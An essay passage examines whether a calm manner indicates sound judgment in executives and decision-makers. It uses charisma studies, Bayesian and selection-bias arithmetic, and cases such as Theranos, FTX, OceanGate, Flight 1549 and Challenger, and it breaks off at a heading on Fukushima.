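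Too much charisma may also make leaders less effective. *The Double-Edged Sword of Leader Charisma* (Vergauwe et al., 2018) measured charisma with the Bold, Colorful, Mischievous and Imaginative scales of a personality test. Hogan Assessments' *Too Much Charisma Can Make Leaders Look Less Effective* reports that, in a sample of 204 business leaders, those who scored higher on these scales also seemed more charismatic to their subordinates. The choice of scales is awkward, however, because Mischievous was one of the scales that best predicted misconduct in research by Muller, Hall and Winterberg.

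In a second sample of 306 leaders, colleagues gave the best ratings to those with moderate charisma. But according to the British Psychological Society, the more charismatic the leaders were, the more effective they considered themselves.

Vergauwe and colleagues think that leaders with little charisma pay too little attention to strategy, while very charismatic leaders neglect operations, the everyday work of getting things done. Neglecting operations would be a serious fault in someone leading work on a dangerous technology, because checking that a shutdown mechanism works is part of that everyday work. But many of the leaders in the study worked for one aerospace company, and the ratings measured how effective their colleagues thought they were.

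According to *Charismatic Leaders: Too Much of a Good Thing*, leaders who cope well with stress seem able to be more charismatic before their colleagues begin to rate them lower. Their calm may keep a bold, colorful personality's excesses in check, or it may make those excesses look better to colleagues.

Boards do not protect charming executives forever. In *The Price of Prominence*, Hennig and colleagues studied more than 4,000 chief executives of large and medium-sized American companies and found that more extraverted ones may face a greater risk of dismissal when performance declines. Boards appear to give prominent people more of both the credit and the blame. Dismissing them after a decline helps shareholders, who can recover from a bad year, but it comes too late if the first clear sign of bad judgment is a disaster.

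The strongest defender of charisma is the psychologist John Antonakis, who treats it as a set of signals a leader sends through metaphors, stories, moral conviction, ambitious goals and an animated voice. In an experiment published in 2022, he and his colleagues hired temporary workers for a charity's fundraising campaign and had an actor give them either an ordinary speech or a charismatic one. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17 percent more, a gain similar to that from paying people by results. This is better evidence than most research on charisma offers, because the researchers randomly assigned the speeches and measured output instead of opinions. The experiment shows that charisma can make people work harder at a task, but it did not test whether charismatic leaders are good at choosing which tasks to pursue.

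Antonakis has also shown that people can learn charisma. In 2011, he, Marika Fenley and Sue Liechti randomly assigned 34 managers to a training group or a control group, and three months later colleagues rated the trained managers as more charismatic. Such training could help a capable engineer who speaks in a monotone get a board to listen. It also makes it harder for a board to choose between two candidates, since either may already have had lessons in executive presence.

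## How far should a calm manner change an assessor's estimate?

An assessor who knows that coaching and charm can mislead her can still give a calm manner some weight. The right amount depends on how much more common calm is among people with sound judgment than among people with poor judgment.

### The arithmetic of a weak sign

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The assessor starts with the odds that a candidate has sound judgment and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

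odds afterwards = odds before × (share of sound deciders who look calm ÷ share of poor deciders who look calm)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of sound deciders and 80 percent of poor ones look calm in an interview. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. If an assessor began with even odds that a candidate had sound judgment, a calm manner would move the odds to 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53 percent. If she began at 20 percent, it would raise her estimate to about 22 percent.

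Calm changes the estimate so little here because most poor deciders look calm too. Agitation is rarer, so it changes the estimate more. With the same invented numbers, 10 percent of sound deciders and 20 percent of poor ones look agitated, so an agitated candidate's chance of having sound judgment falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If these percentages were true, an assessor would have a reason to prefer a calm executive to an agitated one.

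But small changes in the percentages can remove that reason or reverse it. Every number in this table is invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Situation | Sound deciders who look calm | Poor deciders who look calm | Likelihood ratio for calm | Chance of sound judgment if calm | Chance if agitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interview | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Everyone has had coaching | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
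| A safety test has just failed | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% | 67% |

In the last row, candidates with sound judgment are more likely than others to look agitated, because more of them understand how serious the failure is. Calm is therefore slight evidence against a candidate's judgment.

Assessors can also make weak evidence look strong by counting it more than once. Suppose five directors watch the same interview and each gives the candidate a high mark for composure. If each mark were separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the five would multiply to about 1.8 and raise a 50 percent estimate to 64 percent. But the directors all watched one performance, so the estimate should still be close to 53 percent. A single director makes the same mistake by scoring "composure", "confidence" and "gravitas" on separate lines of a form. A reference from someone who saw the candidate handle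 a factory fire can count as separate evidence because it describes another occasion.

### From correlations to chances

Psychologists usually report correlations, which are harder to interpret than percentages. If two traits follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the chance that someone above average on one is also above average on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation and arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

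The formula comes from the geometry of a round cloud of points. Each point represents a person, with calm plotted on one axis and everything that affects judgment but is unrelated to calm on the other. People with above-average calm fill one half of the cloud, and people with above-average judgment fill another half, tilted relative to the first. If calm and judgment were unrelated, the tilt would be 90 degrees, and half of the calm people would have above-average judgment. A correlation of *r* reduces the tilt to the angle whose cosine is *r*, which is 84.3 degrees for a correlation of 0.10. The two halves then overlap across 95.7 of the 180 degrees each one spans, so 53 percent of the calm people have above-average judgment.

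So a correlation of 0.10 is about as informative as the likelihood ratio in the ordinary interview. Even a correlation of 0.42, about the best any single hiring method achieves, corresponds to only 64 percent.

An exceptionally calm candidate may deserve less extra credit than the correlation implies. With a correlation of 0.10, someone calmer than 98 percent of people has about a 58 percent chance of above-average judgment. However, Li and Tze (2021) point out in *Analytic and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Common-Language Effect Size Estimate* that the formula behind this estimate is valid only when the two traits follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. Calm and judgment may not meet these conditions. The calmest people probably include some who don't understand the danger and some who feel very little, and if so, 58 percent is too high.

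### How selection can reverse the sign

Researchers often study leaders who have already passed a selection process, which can make a trait unrelated to judgment look like a sign of poor judgment. Suppose a board has equal numbers of calm and agitated candidates, and half of each group has sound judgment. Calm doesn't predict judgment among these candidates. But if the board rejects only the agitated candidates with poor judgment, half of its calm appointees will have sound judgment, and all of its agitated appointees will. A researcher who studied only the appointees might wrongly conclude that boards should favor agitated candidates.

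This can happen even when calm is a good sign. Suppose a board considers 50 calm candidates, 30 of whom have sound judgment, and 50 agitated candidates, 20 of whom do. If it rejects 25 of the 30 agitated candidates with poor judgment and appoints everyone else, 20 of the 25 agitated appointees (80 percent) will have sound judgment, compared with 30 of the 50 calm ones (60 percent).

Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when two things affect who gets into a sample. Geneticists face the same problem when a study includes unusually many people with a disease, because genetic variants that raise the risk then become associated with the disease's other causes. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) warns that the bias can inflate, weaken or reverse an estimated effect.

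A recent dispute about child prodigies raises the same issue. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis drew on 19 studies of 34,000 high achievers and found that, at the highest adult levels, "peak performance is negatively correlated with early performance". Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a reply by Michel Nivard, who argues that the two are positively related in the whole population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. His objection means that a negative correlation among the elite is not evidence that early success is harmful.

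The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb bases advice on this kind of selection. Given two successful heart surgeons, one who looks the part and one who looks like a butcher, he would choose the second. As Mr Porter reports, he reasons that this surgeon must have overcome a great deal of prejudice to succeed. This is a good argument if patients and hospitals did hold the surgeon's looks against him and surgeons need skill to succeed, but not if he got his post through family connections.

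An assessor needs to know how the candidates reached her shortlist. If their employers promoted calm people readily but agitated people only for outstanding results, the agitated candidate is probably the better one. If anyone could apply and nobody has screened the applicants, she has no such reason to prefer the agitated candidate.

### When everyone in the sample is calm

Selection can also hide a relationship without reversing it. Range restriction occurs when the people in a study vary less than the applicants the assessor wants to know about. *Direct Selection* illustrates this with the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between people's scores on the two tests was 0.66 overall, but 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

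Someone who believes in composure could use this to explain why calm did not predict success among the chief executives whom ghSMART had graded, since nearly all of them got good grades for it. Researchers can correct for range restriction if they know *U*, the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the people studied:

corrected *r* = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²)

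In the college example, *U* is about 1.95 and the formula turns 0.43 into 0.68, close to the true figure.

This correction is easy to overdo, however. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier researchers had corrected too much and so had considerably overestimated how well hiring methods predict performance. If an employer hires the top half of applicants based only on a test, *U* for that test is 1.67. But most studies test current employees, whom the employer chose in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the other method has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, the spread of test scores usually shrinks by no more than a tenth. One earlier analysis raised a correlation from 0.29 to 0.62 by correcting for range restriction and for errors in measuring performance, even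 though 78 percent of its studies used current employees.

The boards in the ghSMART data hardly favored calm candidates, so their choices probably did little to narrow the range of composure among the people hired. Earlier promotions may have narrowed it more, but an assessor choosing among finalists faces that same narrow range, so the uncorrected correlation is the right one for her. Even a large correction, which assumes that boards hired only the calmest half, would raise a correlation of 0.10 only to 0.17, and a 53 percent chance to 55 percent.

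### What it costs to look calm

The percentages also change when candidates know what assessors reward. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal everyone would like to send stays informative only if people with the quality employers want can send it more easily than people without it.

Composure does not reliably meet Spence's condition that a signal be easier to produce for people who have the quality it indicates. An executive who has handled many emergencies can stay calm with little effort, which fits the theory. But an executive who doesn't know that the backup system is missing also stays calm without effort, while a colleague who does know may have to struggle. Among people with little experience of emergencies, looking calm can therefore be easiest for those who understand the situation least. Coaching also makes it easier to look calm, whether or not a person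 understands the situation.

Customised job proposals lost their value as a signal in the same way. On Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs, writing a proposal for a particular job used to take time. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that a proposal one standard deviation more customised improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer customised proposals, because the workers who sent them made more effort and were more likely to complete the job. Once language models let workers produce such proposals with little effort, customisation no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish.

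Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information about ability. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, though the actual effects may have been smaller. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site after it introduced its own writing tool in April 2023. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, but the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent, with the largest drop among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site.

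Learning a calm manner takes longer than clicking a button, so composure is unlikely to lose its value as quickly as those letters did. Still, a few weeks of coaching cost very little compared with a chief executive's pay. It would also be sensible for boards to rely on past work, as the employers did, although this favors established people over newcomers.

Assessors can make composure less informative by giving it too much weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model the behaviour an assessor sees as a person's natural behaviour plus an adjustment made to impress her. The adjustment grows with the weight she gives the behaviour, how easy it is to fake, and the person's skill at gaming the assessment. The more she rewards calm, the more it reflects people's skill at performing it. Frankel and Kartik advise committing in advance to giving such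 behaviour less weight than it seems to deserve, which reduces the incentive to fake it. In one of their examples, an assessor who keeps adjusting to people's behaviour settles on a weight of 0.7, but would make more accurate decisions with a weight of about 0.6.

*Muddled Information* (2019), by the same economists, shows that letting more people see someone's behaviour can make it less informative to those who were already watching. An executive whose interview will also reach investors and journalists has more reason to rehearse.

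Higher stakes can make a signal more informative, though. *Stakes and Signals* examined a standardised test in Brazil that was used to evaluate schools for some students and to decide admission to top universities for similar students. When admission was at stake, the gap between rich and poor students was wider, probably because richer students prepared more, but the scores predicted college results better. Preparation may have reflected something that also helps at college, and an executive who rehearses carefully for an interview may likewise prepare carefully for an emergency. An assessor could find out more directly by asking when the company last practised a shutdown.

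### When calm should count for more

Composure deserves more weight when it is hard to fake and the person is facing a real danger they understand. The best case is someone who has stayed composed through several real emergencies, with no time to rehearse, and who demonstrably understood the danger. Surprise makes composure harder to fake, and proof of understanding rules out calm that comes from ignorance.

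Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75 percent of sound deciders and 50 percent of poor ones would stay calm in such an emergency. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so staying calm in one emergency would raise the probability that someone is a sound decider from 50 to 60 percent. Staying calm in three would raise it to about 77 percent if each were independent evidence. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a placid person with poor judgment would probably stay calm in all three, so the figure would be somewhat lower. But three emergencies would still provide much more information than three directors' opinions of one interview.

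Assessors should also compare people with their own usual manner. This is fairer to autistic people and to people from more restrained cultures, and it makes a change easier to notice. If an engineer who is calm in every meeting becomes agitated while describing the shutdown mechanism, the assessor has learned little about the engineer's judgment but has a good reason to examine the mechanism.

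## How have persuasive executives kept boards and regulators from checking their claims?

An engineer's agitation is a good reason to examine a shutdown mechanism, but an assessor can do so only if the company lets her. An executive with something to hide has to get her to accept a substitute for that examination, and a persuasive manner helps. Court records and official reports on three failed companies, Theranos, FTX and OceanGate, describe five ways of getting a substitute accepted.

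The simplest way executives have avoided checks is to offer assurance instead of data. An assessor asks for test results and gets a confident answer, a demonstration, or a certificate that covers something else. Many people don't ask again because doing so would seem like calling the executive a liar.

Executives can also give different accounts to different people. They may tell investors that the mechanism is finished, but tell the regulator that it is still experimental and needs no inspection yet. Nobody notices the contradiction unless investors and the regulator compare what they were told.

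Prestigious backers can each assume that another has checked a company's claims, so the company may collect many endorsements even though nobody has examined its technology. For example, an investor might put money in because a former cabinet minister sits on the board, while the minister assumes that such a large investor must have examined the technology.

Some executives control who may speak to the board. If engineers can reach directors only through the chief executive, directors hear about a failed test from the person with the most reason to play it down.

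Finally, executives have described critics as emotional or disloyal, which moves the argument from how the technology works to the critic's character. Composure probably helps most here, because a calm executive looks more reasonable than a frightened engineer.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run fast, accurate blood tests on a drop from a fingertip. The Edison, the only Theranos device that tested patients' blood, ran 12 types of test. Employees testified that it consistently failed quality checks and that they told Holmes so at the time, according to the appeal court's opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). In January 2022, a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. The jury acquitted her of the charges about patients and could not agree on three others. The appeal court upheld the convictions.

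Theranos gave important visitors a demonstration instead of data. Staff took their blood in a room with a Theranos device, which appeared to be testing it. The device was actually running a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Prosecutors said that one investment fund sent Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, two pages of questions to avoid any confusion about what the technology could do. They answered that it had no limitations.

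In 2015, Theranos reported total income of about $1.9 million to the tax authorities, while documents it gave to one investor projected a profit of $230 million by the end of that year. An investor who asked for the tax return as well would have had good reason to worry, even allowing for the difference between projected and reported income.

Theranos's directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the retired general James Mattis. The Washington Post, in a passage reprinted in KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company*, wrote that their reputations lent the company "credibility, connections and heft". The directors had little expertise in laboratory medicine. Holmes and Balwani led investors to believe that the military was using the device in the field. Investors could have exposed this central lie by asking Mattis, who testified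 that the military had never done so.

They could also have called Pfizer. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered technical questions in an "oblique, deflective, or evasive" way, and the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Holmes later put Pfizer's logo on a favorable report that Pfizer had not approved, and investors took the report as independent proof.

Kevin Hunter, a consultant to the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which offered Theranos tests in its stores from 2013, asked for the right evidence. According to customers who sued both companies, in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), he wanted a reputable laboratory to run the same tests in parallel. He also wanted to tour the Theranos laboratory, place someone in its offices and open the device. None of this happened, and Walgreens relied instead on a two-page report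 from a four-hour meeting at Johns Hopkins, where nobody had analysed the device. Walgreens then asked Hunter to stay away from meetings with Theranos so that it could "get this thing done".

These are the plaintiffs' allegations. Walgreens replied that Theranos had insisted throughout that its devices worked, and that Walgreens learned the truth from a newspaper. Courthouse News' *Walgreens will pay more than $30 million in settlement over Theranos fraud* reports that the judge thought there was enough evidence for a jury to find Walgreens "willfully blind". Walgreens settled 11 days later.

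Persuasion was probably only part of the reason for Walgreens' behaviour. The plaintiffs quote its chief financial officer as writing that the company needed "a profit rocket now", and they say it feared that a competitor would sign with Theranos first. These pressures would have given Walgreens its own reasons to avoid checking Theranos's claims, so Theranos's chief executive would not have needed much charm to prevent a check.

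Holmes seemed less composed to people inside Theranos. Her laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, who already had the data, testified that she was very nervous and upset, but not surprised, when he raised problems shortly before the 2013 launch. Holmes later threatened to sue Rosendorff and two other former employees who had talked to a journalist. One of them was Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had taken his concerns to Holmes directly.

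The US agency that oversees blood laboratories inspected the laboratory without notice in late 2015 and found problems that put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy".

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had none of Holmes's polish. He wore shorts and a crumpled T-shirt to meet politicians and investors, and fidgeted in interviews. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested more than $200 million in FTX and later published an admiring profile of him, which described how he had played a video game during his pitch to the partners, who loved him.

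Sam Bankman-Fried seemed unusually frank. In a Bloomberg podcast in April 2022, he explained one popular type of crypto investment so bluntly that the columnist Matt Levine said it sounded like a Ponzi business. Listeners could easily conclude that someone so open about his industry's faults would be open about his own company's.

Sam Bankman-Fried deliberately cultivated part of his public image. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at his trial that he thought his hair had been valuable to him, and that he gave up a luxury company car for a Toyota because it was better for his image. In November 2023, a jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had let Alameda take customers' money from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and about $8 billion was missing when it collapsed.

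FTX used several of the same methods as Theranos. Bankman-Fried told Congress and regulators that FTX was a safer kind of exchange because its software automatically sold traders' holdings when their losses grew too large. His programmers had secretly exempted Alameda from this rule. Ellison testified that she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid Alameda's debt to FTX's customers.

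John Ray, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, described in a 2023 report how the company had treated internal critics. Brett Harrison, the president of its American business, had complained that the company had no proper management structure. FTX cut his bonus, and a company lawyer told him to apologise to Bankman-Fried. Another lawyer lost their job after raising concerns about Alameda's controls.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said after the collapse that his team had recommended a proper board of directors, and that FTX had crudely told them to go away. The investors who did put money in took no board seats. They could have insisted that an independent accountant compare what FTX owed its customers with what it held for them. Bankman-Fried joked privately that Alameda was far beyond what any auditor could audit. In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published figures from Alameda's balance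 sheet showing that much of its wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. FTX went bankrupt within ten days.

Bankman-Fried's manner impressed people because it suggested he wasn't trying to impress them. An assessor who has learned to distrust polished executives could therefore still be misled by a scruffy one's manner.

### OceanGate

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded, killing five people, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it. After a two-year inquiry, the U.S. Coast Guard announced more than 300 pages of findings and 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). According to Michigan Public (2025), the investigators said Rush had ignored warnings, had been negligent, and would probably have faced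 criminal charges had he lived.

Much of the evidence that OceanGate's submersible Titan was unsafe was available years before it imploded. The Jerusalem Post reports that Titan repeatedly dived to about 3,800 meters with a window rated for 650 meters. Its hull was made of carbon fiber, which had little record of surviving repeated dives that deep. In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote an inspection report listing safety problems and asked for the hull to be scanned for flaws. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, fired him. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. The Coast Guard's investigators thought the government had missed a chance to intervene.

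The same year, more than 30 people in the submersible industry signed a letter urging Rush to have an independent body certify the vessel, but he refused. OceanGate argued publicly that certification slowed innovation and that operator error caused most accidents. That argument was about submersibles in general, but the critics had asked for data about one hull. When an expedition leader warned Rush by email that he was endangering his clients, Rush replied that he was tired of people using safety to block innovation and that he took such warnings as a serious personal insult.

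OceanGate dismissed employees to discourage others from raising safety concerns, according to The Independent's *Titan sub disaster report latest* (2025). Ars Technica's *Titan sub implosion caused by absolutely bonkers “toxic workplace environment”* (2025) reports that investigators found OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid regulators. The company's directors included a retired Coast Guard admiral, whose presence may have reassured customers.

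In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced, and its sensors recorded a lasting change in the hull. OceanGate did not properly investigate, and according to PortNews, it then stored Titan in conditions that probably weakened it further.

Unlike Holmes and Bankman-Fried, Rush risked his life on his claims, so his confidence was probably sincere. An assessor who had tried to find out whether he was lying might well have decided, correctly, that he was not, and then boarded the submersible. Scanning the hull would have been more useful than assessing his honesty.

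### What the three cases cannot show

Theranos, FTX and OceanGate are well known because they ended in fraud or disaster, so they can't show how often calm executives deceive or whether the five methods are good warning signs. Honest companies also keep partners from opening their devices, to protect trade secrets. They recruit eminent directors, and they sometimes fire people who complain. To judge how worrying a refused inspection is, an assessor would need to know how often honest companies refuse too.

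The cases are better evidence about checks. In each one, somebody asked for a specific test or document that would probably have revealed the problem, but the people who could have insisted on it did not.

### Listening for deception in earnings calls

On earnings calls, chief executives of listed companies present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. Researchers can study these calls at both honest and dishonest companies. When a company later has to restate its accounts, researchers can examine how its executives spoke while the published figures were wrong.

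Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, analysed what chief executives said in 17,150 calls between 2003 and 2007. They counted words such as "I", words for anxiety and words for strong positive emotion, and built a statistical model to predict which calls were deceptive. They tried four definitions of deception. The strictest required both a restatement and formal enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and 274 calls met it.

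Under this definition, the model gave a deceptive call a higher score than a truthful one 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Under the loosest definition, the rate was 57 percent. The rates were slightly higher for chief financial officers, at 58 to 67 percent. The model performed at least as well as models based on accounting figures.

The table gives the results for chief executives under the strictest definition. Whether a call counts as suspicious depends on how many calls the assessor is willing to flag.

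| Calls flagged | Deceptive calls caught | Truthful calls wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious half | 67% | 50% | 2.1% |
| Most suspicious 30% | 44% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Most suspicious 10% | 25% | 10% | 3.9% |

With the tightest cutoff, the model would catch about 68 of the 274 deceptive calls. It would also flag roughly 1,670 calls labelled truthful. Some of those may have involved undiscovered fraud, but going by the labels, an assessor who treated every flagged executive as a liar would be wrong about 96 percent of the time.

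A flag is still evidence, because deceptive calls were about 2.5 times as likely as truthful ones to be flagged. That likelihood ratio is much larger than most of those suggested earlier for composure. If an assessor already thought, for other reasons, that there was an even chance of deception, a flag would raise her estimate to about 71 percent. That would justify a closer look at the accounts, but not a conclusion about the person.

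Anxious language is little help in spotting deceptive executives. Larcker and Zakolyukina found that deceptive chief executives used fewer anxiety words and more words of extreme positive emotion. The researchers had expected more anxiety words, because liars are supposed to feel guilty and afraid. The difference in anxiety words is too small for a listener to notice, since chief executives on average used fewer than three in a call of typical length.

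In *Analyzing Speech to Detect Financial Misreporting*, Hobson, Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012) used commercial software to look for signs of cognitive dissonance in chief executives' voices. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of saying something that conflicts with one's beliefs or self-image. The software's scores predicted later restatements involving irregularities 11 percent better than chance. If chance is 50 percent, that means an accuracy of about 56 percent if the figure is relative, or 61 percent if it is absolute. The scores were still associated with these restatements after the researchers accounted for warning signs in the companies' figures. Hobson and colleagues warn that the software's workings are secret and that it may have detected some other emotion.

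Newer methods have produced more impressive numbers, such as the 85 percent accuracy of a model described in the Strategic Management Society's *A new study uses machine learning to predict CEO deception*. But accuracy can be misleading when fraud is rare. In Larcker and Zakolyukina's data, the tightest cutoff was 89 percent accurate, but calling every executive honest would have been more than 98 percent accurate.

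Two tests from 2026 had differing results. One, *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026), compared 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls from similar companies. A model using the transcripts ranked the restating company above a matched one 63 percent of the time. A model using only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and late filings, did so 65 percent of the time. Adding the transcripts to those facts did not improve the result, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful gain. What executives said may mostly have reflected the kind of company they ran.

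Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, got much better results from audio. They analysed recordings of 1,039 question-and-answer sessions, 212 of them from companies that later told the SEC that a financial report would be late. Their model ranked a late filer above another company about 89 percent of the time, while a checklist of evasive answers applied to the text did so only 55 percent of the time. They conclude that the recordings show how managers answer under pressure.

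This may be right, but late filing is not fraud, and the model could be detecting something else. The model still scored 83 percent when Chen and Zhang scrambled the order of the sound within each call, so most of its success did not depend on how an answer followed a question. Small, struggling companies may sound different, for example because they use worse telephone lines. Unlike Efe and colleagues, Chen and Zhang did not compare their model with one that used public facts about the companies.

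Professional experience doesn't ensure that auditors detect deception by executives. *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which experienced auditors judged chief executives' statements from earnings calls. They were less accurate when the company was a fraud. The researchers suspected that auditors learn to overlook signs of fraud because most clients are honest and wrongly accusing one leads to an unpleasant conversation with its management.

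## Were the people who decided well in technological emergencies calm?

Executives can rehearse their manner for an interview or an earnings call, but few people can do so for a real emergency. After some emergencies, investigators have collected recordings, computer logs and sworn testimony, so we can compare how people behaved with what they knew and decided. Four famous cases include calm and agitated people, and good and bad decisions. They can't show how often calm people decide well, because four other cases might show a different pattern. For Flight 1549, a recording captured the decision itself, but the evidence about manner in the other cases is largely what people remembered after a disaster.

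### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board got out, but a flight attendant and four passengers were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

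Sullenberger knew he was below 3,000 feet, over a city, in a plane whose engines would not restart. He considered LaGuardia and an airport in New Jersey, decided he could reach neither, and told the controller he would be in the Hudson. On the cockpit recording, he speaks in short, even sentences. Seconds before touchdown, he asked his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, whether he had any ideas, and Skiles said no.

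In a television interview a few weeks after the emergency, Sullenberger described a sickening feeling in the pit of his stomach, the worst of his life, and said he had to force himself to be calm and use his training. Someone who heard only his voice would have judged correctly that he was deciding well, but would have mistakenly thought he felt calm.

Investigators later had pilots try to reach a runway from the same position in a simulator. Pilots who turned back at once reached one in 8 of 15 attempts. In another attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, because a real crew would need time to understand the problem, and did not reach a runway. Falling short would have meant crashing in a city, so the river was the better choice, and would have been even if some passengers had drowned.

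Training and checklists helped, though neither fit the situation well. The crew had never practised landing on water in a simulator, and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the industry's lack of training and guidance on ditching among the causes of the damage to the plane. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the plane would be above 20,000 feet, and Skiles had time for only about a third of it. Sullenberger switched on a small backup generator long before that step in the checklist, which kept the plane's automatic flight protections working. The crew's general training probably mattered more, because each pilot knew which tasks were his.

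Stress still affected Sullenberger's flying. The same list of causes includes his difficulty keeping his intended speed on the final approach because of "task saturation", which means having more to do than anyone can attend to. A person can therefore sound steady without having attention to spare.

The passengers were also lucky. According to *Sully's Challenge*, a reprint of the official report, the success of the ditching "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances". The plane came down in daylight, on calm water, near boats that could pick people up. *Survival on the Hudson* (Rosenkrans, 2010) points out that people stood on the wings without life vests or life lines.

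### The night before Challenger's launch

The managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had much more time. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the forecast for launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, so that the rings would move too slowly to hold back hot gas. On the coldest earlier flight, when the rings were at 53°F, more soot had blown past them than on any other flight.

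In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch until the rings reached 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, argued that the data did not justify a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

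Four Thiokol managers made the final decision. Two of them, Robert Lund and Jerald Mason, remembered an "unemotional, rational discussion", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. They had an obvious reason to remember it that way. Hardy also called the engineers' presentations professional, though he had heard others describe the teleconference as heated.

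Two of the engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, were less restrained. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table, sketched the joint, and stopped when he realised he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly grabbed photographs of the soot and tried once more. He later referred to "my fighting that night". The testimony describes insistence, which isn't quite the same as agitation, but both men showed far more alarm than the managers and their judgment was better.

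Nothing in the managers' testimony suggests that they dismissed Boisjoly because he was upset. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone then pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more, but the warmer flight made temperature look less important.

The comparison was misleading because it included only flights with damage. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. O-rings showed damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare and may not have had every temperature, but this calculation would have helped them more than a calmer or more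 forceful delivery.

They also had to meet an unusual standard of proof. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a rocket was ready. That night, Lund testified, the company tried to prove that it would fail, but could not. Lund had first recommended a delay, but changed his mind after Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

Mason said that NASA's reaction had made little difference to him and would have affected junior engineers more than managers. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. If the Commission was right, the managers gave in to pressure without losing their composure, and at least Mason may not have noticed that he was giving in.

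### Seawater at Fukushima

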